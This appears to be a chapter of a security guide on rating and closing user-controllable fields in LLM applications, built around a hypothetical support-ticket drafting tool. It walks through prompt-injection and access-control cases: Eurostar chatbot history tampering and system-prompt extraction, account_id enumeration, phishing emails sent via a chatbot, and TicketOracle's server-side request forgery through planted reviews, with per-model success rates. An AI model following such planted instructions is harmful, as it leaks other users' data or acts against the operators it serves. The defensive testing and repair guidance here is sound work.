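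In coding tasks with Fable 5.1, Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%. However, the number of scenarios that broke at least once fell only from 31 to 18 out of 40. A company that judges a filter by single attempts will therefore overestimate its value against someone who can retry. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which attackers broke in 78.6% of screen-control tests within 200 attempts, and in 57.1% with safeguards on.

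Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points apply less to the drafting tool, because a dishonest employee works with the real system every day and colleagues will notice repeated attempts only if the company records them.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. An assessor should look up the figures for the model the application actually uses.

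### Testing the button

To test Regenerate, an assessor can plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a made-up word, in 20 invented tickets and generate 50 drafts for each. A program can check for the word, so the result doesn't depend on a fallible judge. Refund promises can take many forms, so when the attack aims to produce one, someone has to read at least the drafts that an automatic judge flags.

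The report should give the share of tickets with at least one success after 1, 10 and 50 attempts, along with the number of successes for each ticket. If 20 tickets are each drafted 50 times and 20 of the 1,000 drafts succeed, the overall rate is 2% however the successes are spread. If each ticket succeeds once, the model occasionally complies with almost any ticket. If two tickets account for ten successes each, something in those two works a fifth of the time, and the assessor should find out what it is.

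An attack that fails on all 50 runs of a ticket may still work occasionally. With a true success rate of 6%, 50 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The assessor should also run the same tickets an equal number of times without the planted instruction, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for jailbreak tests. A model may offer a refund unprompted in some drafts, and those should not be counted as successes for the attacker.

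### Fixed settings and limits

Setting the temperature to zero only partly solves the problem of repeated attempts. The software then always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same request gets the same draft every time and retrying it is pointless. But a planted instruction that succeeds under that setting succeeds every time, and after a failure any change to the input gives the attacker another chance. The drafting tool's menus offer six tones and ten languages, so it can send 60 different requests about one ticket without any free text. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deterministic settings only as a control in tests, because a test that relies on them misses the variation users will see. Some current models offer no temperature setting, and employees who press Regenerate usually want a different draft.

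A limit on retries works better because it bounds *k* directly. To keep the chance of success at or below *r*, the limit has to satisfy

*k* ≤ ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 2% and the company accepts a 5% chance of a successful attack, the formula allows two attempts. A limit of five would raise the chance to 9.6%, which may be acceptable if an employee reads every draft before sending it. A limit is not enough for a ticket on which the attack works 20% of the time, because even one attempt exceeds the 5% target and five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success.

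Retries should count against the same limit as new messages. If an application allows 20 messages an hour but doesn't count retries, a user can make unlimited attempts at each of 20 requests. In the drafting tool, pressing Generate again on the same ticket is a retry, even with a new tone. The server should therefore count model calls both per ticket and per employee, whichever button triggered them. Two colleagues could split their attempts on one ticket if the server counted only by employee, and one employee could try the same trick on many tickets if it counted only by ticket.

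Neither counter stops a customer from submitting the same complaint ten times, since each copy gets its own first draft. Preventing this requires a limit on submissions through the support form or a check for near-identical tickets.

The company also needs to keep the drafts that employees reject. If Regenerate overwrites the old draft, the log will contain the draft with a refund promise but not the 30 refusals before it, so an investigator might take the promise for a rare accident. Each entry should record the employee, the ticket, the model, the time and the full text of the draft. Storing only the drafts that a program recognises as refusals would be unreliable, because the absence of refusal phrases is weak evidence of what an answer contains, as the keyword judge showed.

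Rejected drafts contain customers' details, so they need the same access rules and deletion dates as the tickets. The company can also use them to set an alert for tickets where several drafts are rejected before one is sent. The alert will sometimes flag an employee who only disliked the style, but reading the rejected drafts in order usually shows whether that was the reason.

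## Rating a reachable field and closing it

Limiting retries makes a successful attack less likely, but how unlikely it needs to be depends on what the attack could achieve. Getting the model to write a poem for an employee costs the company a few cents, while getting it to include a stranger's address in a reply to a customer is a data breach. User control of a field is therefore a finding whose severity depends on what the model and the code around it can then read or do.

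### A rating from four facts

An assessor needs four facts about each field:

- who can write it
- the role in which the model reads it, if the model reads it at all
- which data and tools the model has
- whether misuse affects anyone besides the writer

The last two facts determine the possible harm, so the rating starts there.

| Rating | What someone can do through the field |
|---|---|
| None | Change only the answer they receive themselves |
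| Low | Use the product for another purpose at the company's expense, or read instructions that contain no secrets |
| Medium | Influence a text or action that someone else checks before it takes effect |
| High | Read or change data they have no right to, or act in another user's name |

The first two facts adjust the result. A high rating becomes critical if anyone on the internet can write to the field. Any rating drops one level if the attack depends on the model following injected instructions and almost never succeeds in repeated tests on the model in use. The field's role affects how often such attacks succeed, because models usually follow text in the system role more readily than text in a tool result. The rating can't drop for attacks that work however well the model resists injection, such as editing a `message_id` to select a stored draft.

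The assessor should also ask what the person writing to the field could do without the model. An employee who uses the comment box to get a refund promise into a draft could just as easily type it into the reply by hand, so the tool adds little except that the employee can blame it for the promise. The same access gives a customer more, because a customer has no other way to write in the company's name.

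Before any repairs, the drafting tool's fields would rate as follows:

| Field | Who can write it | Role | What it reaches | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | Anyone who can use the support form | Tool | The draft, and other tickets the employee may open | Critical until tests show that attacks rarely work |
| `ticket_id`, with no permission check | Employees | User, then a tool argument | Any customer's ticket | High |
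| `message_id`, with no ownership check | Employees | None | Any stored draft | High |
| `feedback`, `tone`, `language` | Employees | User | The draft's wording | Low |
| `model` | Employees | None | Cost, and resistance to instructions in tickets | Low |

### The Eurostar chatbot

In December 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners publicly disclosed four flaws in the customer service chatbot on the train operator Eurostar's website. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) gives the fullest account. Ross Donald, who leads a testing team at Pen Test Partners, had examined the chatbot under Eurostar's vulnerability reporting programme.

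The page sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every question. A guardrail screened messages, and the server attached a cryptographic signature to those that passed, but on the next request it checked only the newest message's signature. Donald could write a harmless final message, edit an earlier one in the browser, and have the model read the edited text as part of the conversation. He used this to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. Eurostar had built much of what a signed history needs, but the server didn't check every turn.

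Two other flaws were common web vulnerabilities. Eurostar's instructions told the model to format its answers as HTML, and the page displayed that HTML without sanitizing it, so Donald could make the model return markup of his choosing. This is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a page runs script supplied by an attacker. The server also accepted simple strings as conversation and message IDs, when it should have required long random ones like its own. Donald suggested that the two flaws might combine, with one visitor's markup replaying in another visitor's chat, but he did not test this.

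Eurostar's handling of the report attracted as much attention as the flaws. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the testers wrote on 11 and 18 June 2025 without getting an answer. They then contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn and learned that the company had no record of their report because it had since changed its reporting process. At one point Eurostar suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, though Donald wrote that the firm still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

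Critics objected that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. They argued that a vulnerability requires someone to cross a security boundary, with demonstrated harm. Donald demonstrated neither access to other people's data nor any unauthorised action. Anyone can steer a public help chatbot by typing to it, so getting past the guardrail only let him steer it with different text. System prompts aren't necessarily sensitive either, since Anthropic publishes those of its Claude apps and xAI publishes Grok's. The HTML fault was real, but the demonstration affected only the tester's own window. Bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne normally reject this "self-XSS" unless it reaches other accounts.

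On the published evidence, the objection is right about severity, and the edited history rates low on the scale above. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. Donald did not claim otherwise, and said the bigger risk would come once the chatbot could handle personal data. City AM's headline, that the chatbot "left customers exposed", goes further than either party's account.

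The objection is less convincing as a reason to leave the edited history out of a security report. Companies add features to chatbots, and a team that has closed a finding as "expected behaviour" is unlikely to reopen it when the chatbot is given the ability to change bookings. A low rating with a condition attached, such as "high if the chatbot gains access to accounts", takes one line and warns the next developer.

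Four pieces of evidence would have settled the matter:

- The server's list of tools and the permissions of the account it ran under would have confirmed or refuted Eurostar's statement about access.
- The full system prompt would have shown whether it contained a password or an internal address.
- Eurostar's staff could have said whether they read chat transcripts on a page that displays HTML. If so, a visitor's markup could run in an employee's session.
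- A tester with two browser sessions could have put a word in bold in one conversation, then sent that conversation's ID from the other session. If the bold word had appeared there, the flaw would have crossed from one user to another, and the test would have touched no customer's data.

The same HTML fault would be serious in the drafting tool, because a script written by a customer could end up in a draft that an employee opens. It would then run in the employee's logged-in session.

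### An ordinary parameter that opened other people's chats

Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes InternalAssistant, a chatbot for logged-in users. The chatbot scanned incoming messages for injection attempts, and its system prompt instructed the model to protect sensitive information. Each request also included a sequential number named `account_id`.

Praetorian's testers set that number to each value from 1 to 57 and sent the same message each time, asking for a detailed summary of earlier conversations. They sent it five times per value because the answers vary. The chatbot returned summaries of other users' conversations, including names and other personal details. It declined direct requests for the history but complied when the testers presented the request as an analysis, so the model's guardrails did not prevent the disclosure.

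A model can invent a plausible past conversation, so findings of this kind need checking. Repeating the test helps, because an invented history would probably change between runs. Stronger evidence would come from using two test accounts, if one mentions a made-up word and the other then retrieves it.

The server used `account_id` to decide whose conversations the model could draw on. An inventory would list "none" in the field's role column, making it look harmless next to a free-text field. Praetorian calls the flaw critical. It rates high on the scale above because only logged-in users could reach it, but either rating would make it a top priority. Taking the account from the login session would have closed the flaw without changing the model or the prompt.

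The identifier can also arrive in the chat message. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a published case in which a shop's public chatbot looked up orders by number. The order numbers were predictable and the lookup did not check who was asking, so a visitor could get the email address on a stranger's order. Validating the number's format would not have helped, because the stranger's order number was valid.

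Sometimes the harm reaches people who have never used the application. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bug bounty company Intigriti, tested chatbots that email customers a transcript. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email and added a simple instruction in the chat. The chatbot then sent what was in effect a phishing message to someone else, from the support address of the company that ran the chatbot.

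### TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built an application to measure how often a model passes an attack on to the server behind it. TicketOracle answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, `fetch_event_data`, which takes a web address, sends a request to it from the server and returns the response. The same machine runs an administrative interface that lists, creates and deletes users. That interface accepts connections only from the machine itself, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the tool can. Getting the model to call the tool with the interface's address is a form of server-side request forgery.

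The attacker could use the public chat and store text in an event's reviews. In four direct attacks, the attacker asked the chatbot to fetch an internal address. The first looked for open network ports, the second read user records, and the third used an administrative address that deletes or changes records. The fourth made a similar change through an address that returns an empty response, so the researchers confirmed success from the server's log. In the fifth attack, an instruction planted in a review took effect when another visitor asked about the event.

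The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts per attack. The first four columns come from a version without special instructions. For the last column, the system prompt listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Find ports | Read records | Change records | Change records, empty response | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
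| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-oss disclosed no user records when the attacker asked for them directly, but it changed records in all ten attempts of the third attack. A tester who had only asked for the records would have judged it safe. The tool could only send GET requests, the kind that browsers use to load a page, but the administrative interface accepted deletions through them. A developer who didn't know this might assume that the tool could only read data.

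The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches bad addresses before the model reasons about them, but in their design the list is text in the prompt, so its effect still depends on the model. Under the stricter prompt, the planted review's successes fell from five to none on GPT-oss and rose from six to ten on Llama. The review used against the stricter prompt also contained a fake notice that the list now included the internal address, so Llama's rise may come from the better attack and not from the stricter prompt.

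Each set of ten attempts took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on. The shared history probably pushed results towards zero or ten. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally.

Fixing this doesn't require a better model. The server can accept only an event's ID from the model, check it, and build the address itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend blocking outgoing requests to internal addresses and requiring a login on the administrative interface. With those measures in place, the model can't delete a user even if it follows every planted instruction.

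### OWASP on secrets and permissions

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords, keys and descriptions of user permissions out of it. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by watching how the application behaves, even if they never see the exact wording.

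One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP worries that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. But if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, customers can know the figure without harm. If only the prompt enforces it, the bank has a serious problem even while the prompt stays hidden.

The 2026 edition broadened the entry and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). It also recommends designing the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Prompt injection remains first on the list, and excessive agency, which means giving the model too much power to act, has risen to third. The list ranks types of risk across the whole industry, so a particular prompt injection in a chatbot with no tools may still rate low in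 severity.

OWASP says developers must not delegate authorisation to the model, because such checks have to be deterministic and auditable. A permission check in code gives the same answer every time, and its log can record which rule applied. The server can also identify the user from the login session, while the model has only the text of the prompt. If different tasks need different access, OWASP suggests separate agents, each with only the access it needs. The support company's nightly sorting job, for instance, needs to read new tickets but not send email.

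A guardrail outside the model can also help, and OWASP recommends one. Eurostar had one, but it failed because the server applied it to only one of many messages. An assessor should therefore ask which inputs a guardrail covers before giving credit for it.

### Closing the drafting tool's fields

Most of the repairs fit in a small amount of server code. In this version, `employee` comes from the login session and never from the request:

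```python
def check_generate(r, employee):
    if r["tone"] not in TONES or r["language"] not in LANGUAGES:
        raise BadRequest()
    ticket = find_ticket(r["ticket_id"])
    if ticket is None or not may_open(employee, ticket):
        raise NotFound()
    return ticket

def check_regenerate(r, employee):
    ticket = check_generate(r, employee)
    draft = find_draft(r["message_id"])
    if draft is None or draft.ticket_id != ticket.id \
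            or draft.author_id != employee.id:
        raise NotFound()
    if r["model"] not in TESTED_MODELS or len(r["feedback"]) > 500:
        raise BadRequest()
    return ticket, draft
```

Regenerate calls the Generate check first, so a rule added to Generate also applies to Regenerate. The button still gives an attacker more attempts, which only a retry limit restricts.

The fixed instructions stay in a file on the server with no placeholders in them. Employees may still get the model to repeat the text, so the company should leave out anything it wouldn't show them.

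For `tone` and `language`, the fixed list was the better of CodeQL's two repairs because it removes the attacker's text altogether. An employee can still choose any valid combination, including a language that the person checking the draft can't read. To prevent this, the company can limit each employee's list to languages that the employee or a colleague can check.

No list of allowed values can cover `feedback`, so the server puts it in a user message and limits its length. An employee can still ask for a poem or a refund promise, and the model will sometimes comply. The field is still rated low because the employee could write either one without the tool.

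In the chat panel, the server keeps the history and rejects any role the browser supplies. Users can still type text that imitates a system message, and genuine earlier turns can contain harmful text.

The `model` value has to be on a list of models that the company has tested with planted instructions. A user can choose the weakest model on the list, so the company should base the rating for ticket text on that model's results.

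The ownership checks on `ticket_id` and `message_id` stop an employee from opening other people's records by changing an ID. An employee allowed to open a ticket can still misuse its contents, as in any other program.

These checks leave one route open to customers. Suppose a customer's complaint includes an instruction to fetch ticket 4822 and copy its address into the reply. If the employee may open both tickets, the permission check passes, and a stranger's address goes into a draft addressed to the attacker. The model doesn't need to choose a ticket, because the server already tracks which one the employee has open. The developer can keep the `get_ticket` tool but remove its argument, so that it always returns the open ticket. The model then can't request another ticket, and the complaint still arrives in the tool role, where planted instructions worked least often in the water-bottle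 experiment.

The ticket text can't be closed, because the tool's purpose is to read it. A customer may still get a false statement or an unauthorised promise into the draft. The page should display drafts as plain text so that markup in a complaint can't run in the employee's browser. An employee has to read the draft before it goes out, and the payment system should require its own approval for refunds, whatever the reply promised. With those measures, the field rates medium, or low if planted instructions almost never work in tests.

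To check the repairs, the assessor can replay the recorded requests with one bad value each: an unlisted tone, a colleague's ticket, a draft from another ticket, or an added system message. The server should reject each request before it contacts the model provider, so the provider's usage log should show no calls. The assessor has to run the whole set against both buttons.

The ratings need to be reviewed whenever the model is allowed to do something different, even if the fields stay the same. If the company later lets the tool send replies automatically, the request will contain the same values as before, but a promise planted by a customer could go out in the company's name without anyone reading it first. The ticket text's rating would then rise from medium to critical.
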